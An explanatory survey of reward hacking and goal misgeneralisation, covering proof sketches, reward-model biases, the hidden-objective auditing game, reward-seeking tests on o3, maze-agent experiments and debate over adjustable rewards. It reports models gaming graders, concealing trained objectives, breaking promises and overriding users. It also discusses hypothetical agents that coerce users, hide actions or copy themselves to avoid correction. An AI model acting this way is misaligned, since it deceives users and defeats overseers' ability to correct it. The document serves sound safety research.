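A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks one policy above another that is better under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, which give every policy the same return, and ones equivalent to the true reward, which rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

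The proof is short for policies that may toss a coin at the start and then stick to the result. If neither reward is trivial and there are no reversals, the two must share a best policy and a worst one. Both rewards can be rescaled so that these score 100 and 0. Now suppose some other policy scores 60 on the true reward and 70 on the proxy. Following the best policy with probability 0.65 and the worst one otherwise scores 65 on both, which is better than the other policy on the true reward but worse on the proxy. To avoid such a reversal, the rescaled rewards must give every policy the same score. The theorem also holds for policies that choose afresh in each state, but it needs a different proof.

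Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The theorem still holds for the set of policies that come close to the highest proxy return, and for policies that are almost but not quite deterministic. It also holds under a limit on KL divergence, because it requires only a small continuous region of policies. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this second theorem. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. If they did, any reward would rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal.

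A language model samples its words from probabilities that training can adjust continuously, so the finite case offers little reassurance. But the definition of hackability is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if the reversal is tiny or training would never encounter it. The same is true if the policy the proxy undervalues is exceptionally good, so a reward for washing dishes is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a looser definition from a 2024 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reasonable proxy is hackable only if its best policy does worse than the starting policy on the true reward. By that standard, a fall from the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve counts as hacking only if the true score drops below 0, the starting policy's score.

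Skalse and colleagues conclude that a learned reward is best treated as an aid to training a policy, and that developers should check the trained policy before using it. Using a different approach, McKinney and colleagues reach a similar view of preference learning in games.

### Length, lists and flattery

The reversals that occur in practice depend on the data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen ones in preference data sets, and agreement with the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict what people choose. A reward model can fit such choices well by rewarding length and flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes similar biases toward bullet points where prose would be better, needless jargon, and vague statements that touch on many aspects without answering the question. Newer tests, such as those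 in *BiasReducer* (2026), also cover emojis, exclamation marks and hedging.

Length is the best-known of these biases. Developers have tried to correct it for years and have sometimes overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares short correct answers to school mathematics problems with long correct answers, averaging 477 words, and with wrong answers. An older reward model scored the long correct answers higher than the short ones, but some state-of-the-art models scored the long ones lower.

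Length bias is hard to correct partly because length does carry information. Some questions need a long answer, and a reward model that ignores length gets those wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two corrections, one that balances the training data and one that separates length from quality inside the network. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

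It mainly argues that when a designer removes one bias from a reward model, optimisation exploits the others. A reward model relies on several features that correlate with quality, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. After a fix for length, a test for length alone would show an improvement while flattery got worse.

### A model trained to please its reward model

In the examples so far, the language model has drifted into particular habits that were rewarded. A model might instead learn a more general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built such a model and tested whether people could find out what was wrong with it.

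Researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and to computer code that breaks a naming convention, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and research abstracts that described these biases as real. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, using demonstrations and a simulated reward model that actually had those 47.

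The model also began to exploit the other five biases, which no reward had encouraged. In another test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of them about a newly discovered reward-model bias in favour of code blocks. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put its answer in an unnecessary code block. It acted on such articles more often when they described the preferences of reward models than when they described those of, for example, mathematicians. Models that had not been trained on the made-up documents showed much less of this behaviour. So the model had learned something more general than 47 separate habits, and its behaviour could change whenever it met a new description of what reward models score highly.

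Marks and colleagues also trained the model not to reveal any of this, then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its training.

| Team | Access | Time worked | Total researcher-hours | Found the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 | Yes |
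| 4 | Conversation only | over 14 hours | over 70 | No |

The first two teams used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The third team started the model's answers with text that looked like private notes, and noticed that the model's continuations kept mentioning reward models. The decisive step in every successful audit was finding the made-up documents, which were 1 in 10,000 of the texts the teams received.

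That makes the task easier than a real audit, because a real flaw is unlikely to come with documents that explain it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) also reports that an ordinary semantic search of the data, using the first team's prompt as the query, found the documents equally well. The autoencoder did better on a harder test that started from an omelette recipe containing chocolate. Semantic search with the recipe found only other recipes, but the autoencoder features active while the model wrote it included one about reward-model bias. The fourth team's failure is the more worrying result, since outsiders usually have no more access than that team had. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that others can test auditing methods on it.

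### Benchmarks and trained behaviour

Before training on a reward model, a developer can test it on a benchmark. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Five categories cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth category has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Here a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. In the 2025 results, the best model averaged 84.1 per cent overall but scored 66.3 per cent on exact instructions.

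Malik and colleagues then found that these scores predict how well a reward model works for best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. This is not very surprising, since both tasks consist of picking the best of several finished responses.

The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The model started at 54.1, and a version trained directly on the comparisons had reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about that level, and the best one raised it further. But some of the top-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had been built from a different starting model than the language model being trained, or had learned from a different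 set of prompts.

Each of these runs is a retraining test, and the outcome depended on how well the reward matched the learner, as it did for the hand-written rewards in Booth and colleagues' grid. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the top-ranked reward model. They also cite a finding that a language model learns little from even an accurate reward model if that reward model gives similar scores to the responses the language model currently writes.

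*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes. Its ranking of these models correlates only weakly with results after PPO (0.37), though more strongly than the rankings from two older data sets (0.03 and 0.14).

### Reasons, rubrics and ensembles

Many newer reward models generate text before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes how they output a verdict and the reasons for it in text instead of a single number. J1 is trained by reinforcement learning to give the same verdict whichever response comes first. DeepSeek-GRM generates its own principles and critiques and combines several attempts.

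Working through a problem should help most where an answer needs checking, and the RewardBench 2 results fit this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge, scored 89.8 per cent on mathematics, against 77.6 for the best conventional reward model. It scored 80.5 per cent on staying on topic, against 98.4 for the best conventional reward model.

A reward model can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that give reasons for their verdicts and found that the accuracy of those verdicts only weakly predicted how well a language model trained on them would perform. A score that also required sound reasons was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.947 on one data set. One possible explanation is that the language model learns from the reasons behind the verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. For example, a reward model that picks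 the right answer because it is longer would teach the language model to write longer answers.

Rubrics give the judge a written list of criteria that a person can read and change, which is also an advantage of hand-specified rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which criteria that reward the presence of something made up 90.2 per cent of the rubric's weight, and responses grew longer during training. Adding another paragraph may satisfy one more such criterion and rarely lowers the score, so rubrics can repeat the old mistake made with the boat's targets. Criteria that penalise what should be absent were not linked to length in this way, so giving them more weight is an obvious thing to try.

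Ensembles address a different kind of error by combining the scores of several reward models. They use the average, as McKinney and colleagues did in their grid, or, more cautiously, the lowest score. If three models give an odd response 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the average is 0.4 and the lowest score is −0.5, so either method rewards the response less than the first or second model would alone. This helps when the models disagree about unfamiliar text, but not when they have all learned from the same comparisons that longer is better. Aouad and colleagues count ensembles among the methods that reduce over-optimisation, and the title of one paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

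### Comparisons with known answers

A developer can skip the reward model when a program can check the answer, which raises the question of how much an accurate reward helps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained two language models with correct rewards and with several poor substitutes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 (mathematics problems) and SynLogic (logic puzzles).

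| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Wrong answers | 57.0 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 69.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 1.5 |

The correct reward worked best in every case. On mathematics, though, Qwen gained more than half as much from random rewards as from correct ones, and almost as much from rewards for agreeing with its own answers. On the logic puzzles, which neither model could do at the start, only the correct reward led to much learning. Wu and colleagues argue that almost any training brings out an ability if the model already finds the right answer often, but that a new skill requires an accurate reward. They found the same pattern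 on tasks that showed no sign of having leaked into the models' training data.

None of the substitutes was a trained reward model, so the results do not show how one would have compared. But random rewards can also raise scores, so a retraining test for language models needs tasks the model could not already do and a second run with random rewards.

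## A maze agent with the right reward and the wrong goal

In most of the failures so far, the reward was faulty and the agent did what it encouraged. An agent can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the training environments, and several goals may lead to the same behaviour there. In a new situation where those goals lead to different behaviour, the agent may skilfully pursue the wrong one, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

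### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate a new level for every episode, and changed one thing between training and testing.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did in the test |
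|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end of the level | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, usually missing the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | One yellow line, placed at random | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

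The only reward in CoinRun is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the test, the agent dodged enemies and obstacles as well as it had in training, so it had not lost its skills. It had learned something like "move right", which earned as much during training as "get the coin" and was apparently easier to learn. It still collected the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by chance, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

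The maze with the line is different because nothing in training indicates whether the goal is a line or a yellow object, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer meant the line.

The Keys and Chests environment has spare keys, which Zheng and colleagues' Key-Box experiment lacked. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. When keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agent still pursued them as an end in themselves, even though they earned no reward. It went out of its way for keys it could not use, which delayed its reward, and sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

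To distinguish this failure from simple incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for a particular square, and the second is that it chooses each move by a fixed rule based on what is in front of it. They tested the comparison on paths they constructed in a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was about 8 million times more probable under the first explanation than under the second. The second explanation was better for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation is too large for complex environments, so researchers have to judge those cases by watching the agent.

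The CoinRun agent also learned two wrong goals from one correct reward. Its training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state. The critic learned to value the end wall. Over 950 images, it gave much higher values near the end of the level, with the highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The actor learned to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

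More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The cheese agent needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had been placed across quite a large region in training. These fixes require the designer to know what to vary, which is easy in a demonstration built around a single coincidence.

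### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these cheese-seeking networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Each maze had a "decision square" where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes. In the others it usually went to the corner, though in some it reached neither.

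Three distances helped predict the outcome: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. A statistical model using these distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time and made over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". After allowing for the number of steps, the agent was still more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, such as cheese just behind a wall, as if seeing it nearby triggered the pursuit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it follows.

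They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. Eleven channels had high activations at the cheese's position. To check that these channels carried the cheese's location, the researchers replaced the activations in them with those from a different maze. The swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

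Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could also redirect the agent. When the researchers set one point in one of these channels to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The control was partial and weakened for places further from the route to the top right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

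In this study, the network had learned the intended goal of reaching the cheese, along with a goal of reaching the corner that sometimes overrode it. Reading the reward function would have revealed only the first. The researchers found the eleven channels by eye, in a game whose goal is a visible object with a location. A goal such as helping someone has no location on a map, so researchers couldn't look for it in the same way.

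### Goals left over from earlier training

Language models usually go through several stages of training with different rewards, so a goal from an early stage might survive a later one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small mazes. The goal in each stage was an object with one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

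Twelve agents each learned to seek one object. Eight copies of each agent then learned to seek a second object, with a different red or black object for each copy, which produced 96 more agents. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 object pairs, some of which included a colour or shape that no agent had sought in training.

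Nobody had trained the agents to choose between objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

The agents mostly followed shape rather than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the line and the gem, a result that *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced in simplified mazes. Brown and Young link the preference for shape to their convolutional network, a common design for processing images. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so the details of the network or of the drawings must matter too. In both projects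 the reward was the same for colour and shape, so it can't be used to predict which one the agents would follow.

To predict an agent's preferences from its training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a simple imaginary learner that has a value for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The predicted probability of choosing object A over object B is

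P(A) = exp(v_A)/(exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. For each stage of the real training, the program trains the imaginary learner on the same goal. Gradient ascent raises the values of the goal's colour and shape until their sum approaches a ceiling, which reflects how reliably real agents reach their goals.

Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0 and the ceiling is 1. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring:

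| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At the start of the second stage, the red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The agent learns the remaining 0.5 during this stage, split equally between red and ring. The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If offered a blue cross and a blue ring, this agent should choose the cross 42 per cent of the time and the ring 33 per cent, even though its latest training was on a ring.

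Brown and Young saw all three effects in the real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature that appeared in both goals became stronger and held back the value of the new feature. They point out that psychologists have a similar model of conditioning in animals, in which an established signal can block learning about a new one.

The full method allows some features to be learned faster than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents in the complete data set, which includes agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It predicted 87.71 per cent of clear preferences correctly, but on the same data that Brown and Young had used to fit it. In a better test, they fitted a version only to one-stage agents, and it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives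 they tried. An alternative that considered only the last stage did worse. One that considered both stages but ignored their order did almost as well, so the order accounts for little of the variation overall.

These results come from one run per training sequence, one algorithm and one kind of maze. Even so, they give reason to doubt that a final stage of training with a good reward will remove the goals an agent learned earlier.

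### Can reward itself become the goal?

The agents in these mazes learned to pursue corners, crosses and keys. Researchers dispute whether an agent would ever pursue reward itself. Alexander Turner, who also worked on the maze network study, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training does not normally produce such agents. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would choose the reward over the pizza.

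The argument rests on how policy-gradient training uses reward. The training program uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The agent does not usually observe the reward itself. The goal it learns therefore depends on which computations were available to strengthen. In CoinRun, a tendency to move right led to reward, so training strengthened that tendency, and the agent did not need a concept of reward for this to happen. On this view, there is no reason to expect a trained agent to have reward as its goal.

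Turner later limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the essayist Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that searches through plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward does use reward as its target, at least to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

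A different objection applies even to policy gradients. A maze agent has no concept of reward, but a language model has read about reinforcement learning and can work out that a grader, the automated process that scores its answers, is probably checking them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that working out what the grader rewards earns high reward in almost any environment, so a model trained in many environments may come to rely on it. If the model judges the grader correctly, it scores as well as one that shares its developer's aims, so training cannot penalise it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. If Højmark and colleagues are right, the varied training that helps against goals like the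 cheese agent's corner could make this problem worse.

Cases of language models exploiting programmed checks do not settle the dispute. When a model writes the expected answer into its code to pass a test, its goal may be to pass the test or make the job look finished, not to get reward. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* accepts that the evidence is against pure reward optimisers, but thinks it favours a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning might make sufficiently capable models at least partly "fitness-seekers", which aim at something close to what training selects for.

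### A test with conflicting beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a version of the weaker claim. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition is broader than Turner's and includes models that please the grader for some further purpose. OpenAI's examples are avoiding modification and gaining influence later.

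Graders and developers normally want the same things, so the researchers changed what the model believed. Like Marks and colleagues, they trained it on made-up documents, which reported as fact that graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what graders and users like, not how AI models behave, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate.

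Suppose the style is a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, instead of an ordinary loop. If a model uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time when it believes that graders like them and users do not, and 30 per cent when it believes the reverse, the 50-point gap measures how far it follows the grader's preference over the user's. An earlier version of the experiment described only one party's preference and gave misleading results, because models inferred that the other parties shared it.

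To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards graders. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's own leaning.

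They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, whereas they should also have grown if the later snapshots were just better at absorbing documents.

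A second experiment concerned honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

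In each condition, the documents attributed opposite preferences to the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and the late snapshot mostly acted in line with the grader's. The 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had read any documents, which suggests it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. The pattern was similar in a test where the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

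Training a model to cheat on unit tests had the same kind of effect. On comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, trained both cheating models independently.

These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They are weaker evidence about Turner's reward optimiser, because in the tests of code style the model can both complete the task and satisfy the grader. In one more relevant transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones and decided to disregard the user. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, however, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

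The finding about o3 also comes from one training run of one model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous. They had to revise the documents and training settings many times to get reliable measurements, and models sometimes failed to apply a belief in a task even though they could state it when asked. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it. Either way, we can't yet assume that all reinforcement learning of this kind increases reward-seeking as it did in o3.

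### Checking the agent as well as the reward

A designer who inspected the rule "10 for reaching the cheese" would find nothing wrong with it, because it ranks every path through the maze as intended. A new agent trained on it in the original mazes would also pass the retraining test. If the designer then moved the cheese, the agent would often fail, and the designer could not tell from the failure alone whether the reward or the agent was at fault.

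Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing a faulty reward from a misgeneralised goal by how the agent scores on the reward it trained on. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly, as the boat did in CoastRunners, while one with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. This check is simple with a hand-written rule, because "10 for reaching the cheese" remains correct wherever the cheese is.

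A reward network makes the check less reliable than a correct rule would, because the network can misgeneralise as well as the agent. If its training data came only from mazes with cheese in the corner, it might have learned to reward the corner. An agent that went there would score highly, and only someone who already knew the intended goal would notice the problem. The network and the agent could also learn different wrong goals, as the critic and the actor did in CoinRun.

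Researchers can also use a learned reward to try to correct the agent. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) trains a reward model on a language model's preferences, then uses it to continue training a cheese-seeking agent. This can work only if the agent encounters situations where the new reward for reaching the cheese differs from the one for reaching the corner. The same is true of a hand-written reward, which is why a few randomly placed coins helped so much in CoinRun.

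More varied environments cannot separate the grader's approval from the designer's intention in the same way, because every training environment has a grader, and the reward matches the grader's approval wherever the two disagree. To find out which one a model follows, researchers need a test that does not rely on its reward, such as changing its beliefs or examining its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite an example of the second approach from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. The model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

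## A proposal to let a network compute the reward from users and surroundings

An assistant that helps with many kinds of goals, such as fitness and learning a foreign language, cannot rely on a reward designed for one task. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a network that computes a reward for each user's goal from measurements of what happens in the world.

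Silver and Sutton object that current language models learn mostly from people's judgements of answers that no one has acted on yet. For example, an expert might approve a cake recipe without tasting the cake. An agent trained on such judgements can't discover a better method if its raters underrate it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. A person's report also counts if it describes a consequence, such as how the cake tasted.

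An agent that maximised one such measurement would be hard to direct towards whatever a user wants. The network therefore takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, selects or combines signals to suit the request, and outputs a single number. If a user asks for help learning Spanish, that number might be their exam result. Users also report how satisfied they are, and their feedback adjusts the network.

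The proposal is a sketch of a few paragraphs, with no equations or experiments. Huang and Lin, investors in the London laboratory Ineffable Intelligence, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Silver now pursues learning from experience there.

### Getting fitter in two loops

Silver and Sutton describe the scheme as two levels of optimisation. If w stands for the network's weights and r_w for the reward it outputs, one way to write the two problems is

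Inner: π_w = the policy with the highest expected total of r_w

Outer: w* = the w for which π_w earns the best expected user feedback

This proposal resembles the search for an optimal reward in small environments, but it replaces the fitness score with a person's satisfaction, and a single agent keeps learning for months or years while its reward changes.

Suppose a user asks for help getting fitter. The network rewards three signals, each with a weight of 1: thousands of extra steps a day, extra hours of sleep a night, and the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute. The agent is choosing between two plans, with these invented results:

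| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Fall in heart rate | Weekly reward, sleep weight 1 | Weekly reward, sleep weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-evening walks | +4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Lunchtime walks and early nights | +2 | +0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |

The inner loop settles on late-evening walks. The user gets fitter but is tired all day and complains, so the outer loop raises the weight on sleep. Once that weight passes 1.33, the lunchtime plan earns more reward and the agent changes its advice. The user never has to work out how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can direct a large amount of independent learning in this way.

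The outer loop's task is harder than the table suggests. Raising the weight on sleep from 1 to 1.2 leaves the advice unchanged, so the user's satisfaction doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction. Even for a small grid, Zheng and colleagues' outer loop needed far more updates than the number of verdicts any user will give. A developer would probably have to train the network on many users first and then adjust it to each one.

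### Correcting the reward as it goes wrong

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would bring new risks. An agent that acts by itself for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that learns less from human data may be harder to interpret. They also see some safety benefits. The agent could detect that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. Physical experiments take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement. Most important here, people could correct a bad reward by trial and error.

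Silver and Sutton use the well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. With an adjustable reward, the first signs of human concern would change the AI's goal long before that point. People already adjust each other's goals in this way when they see someone gaming a target. Silver and Sutton add that an adjustable reward does not guarantee perfect alignment, and Silver said in a podcast that making it safe would take an enormous amount of research.

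The Atari experiments give this idea some support, because Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward network. But those agents could affect their raters' judgements only by playing the game, whereas an assistant talks to the person who rates it.

### An agent that plans around the correction

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents of this kind, but argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan for their reward would fail. To raise the step count, an agent could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase sleep, or force the user to exercise endlessly. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner. If the reward includes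 the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to make it positive.

A user would soon notice the paint shaker, and the developer would switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this routine works well today, for example with the boat in CoastRunners, and will keep working for some time. It fails when an agent can plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to intervene may hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere.

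The fitness example shows why the agent has an incentive to prevent complaints. Suppose the agent plans ten weeks ahead, scores every week with today's weights, and expects the user to complain after week two. If the user complains, the agent gets 4 a week for two weeks and then 3.5 a week for eight, or 36 in total. If it talks the user out of complaining, which the reward does not penalize, it gets 40.

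If the agent instead maximises whatever reward the network will output in future, it loses nothing from this particular correction, because the lunchtime plan earns 4 under the new weights. But it would gain from steering the user towards feedback that makes reward easier to earn, such as a complaint that leads to a heavy weight on steps. Silver and Sutton also mention in a footnote that one could treat user feedback as the agent's overall objective. In that case, as Byrnes points out, the agent gains by influencing the user directly.

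He also objects to the outer loop. He says the design is vaguely described, but guesses that the loop would choose weights for 100 measurements, such as body mass index or company profits. He calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting would lead a powerful agent to do harm, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help.

That premise is very strong, and Byrnes supports it with examples in which the agent can do almost anything. For an agent that could only send a few messages a day, rewarding some mixture of steps and sleep might be harmless. The objection therefore depends on how capable the agent is. Byrnes accepts this, and expects such agents to be impressive and profitable for quite a while before they become dangerous.

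User approval can also mislead without coercion. In the discussion of Byrnes's reply, one commenter imagined an AI that proposes a convincing plan for making future AI safe but doesn't expect it to work. The AI does this because people would reward the plan more than an admission of failure. Grounded signals such as resting heart rate help to some extent, because flattery doesn't improve them. But the outer loop can correct only what the user has noticed and dislikes.

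### Answers to Byrnes

The same commenter suggested that AI researchers would answer the threat of coercion by saying that an agent is too weak to force anyone to do anything while its values are forming, and that people would penalise it for trying. Byrnes replied that the chess program AlphaZero learns early on that losing its queen is bad, yet still finds good queen sacrifices later. Similarly, an agent that explores well enough to run a company should also find strategies that its early experience discouraged. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program can try sacrifices in millions of practice games, while an agent that tries coercion in the real world may be caught the first time.

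Continual learning is a better defence against misgeneralised goals, and Byrnes accepts much of this argument. If an agent pursues the wrong thing, it gets less reward than it expected and changes its goal. He makes exceptions for actions that nobody can undo, such as editing the reward function, and for things the agent deliberately never tries. For example, people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted never learn to want it, even though taking it would be rewarding.

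Another commenter on Byrnes's reply thought that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable AI, in which case a solution would exist by the time it was needed. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to deal with flagrant lying and cheating, because developers can see and penalise it. Failures that nobody sees would remain, and they would not stop a product from selling.

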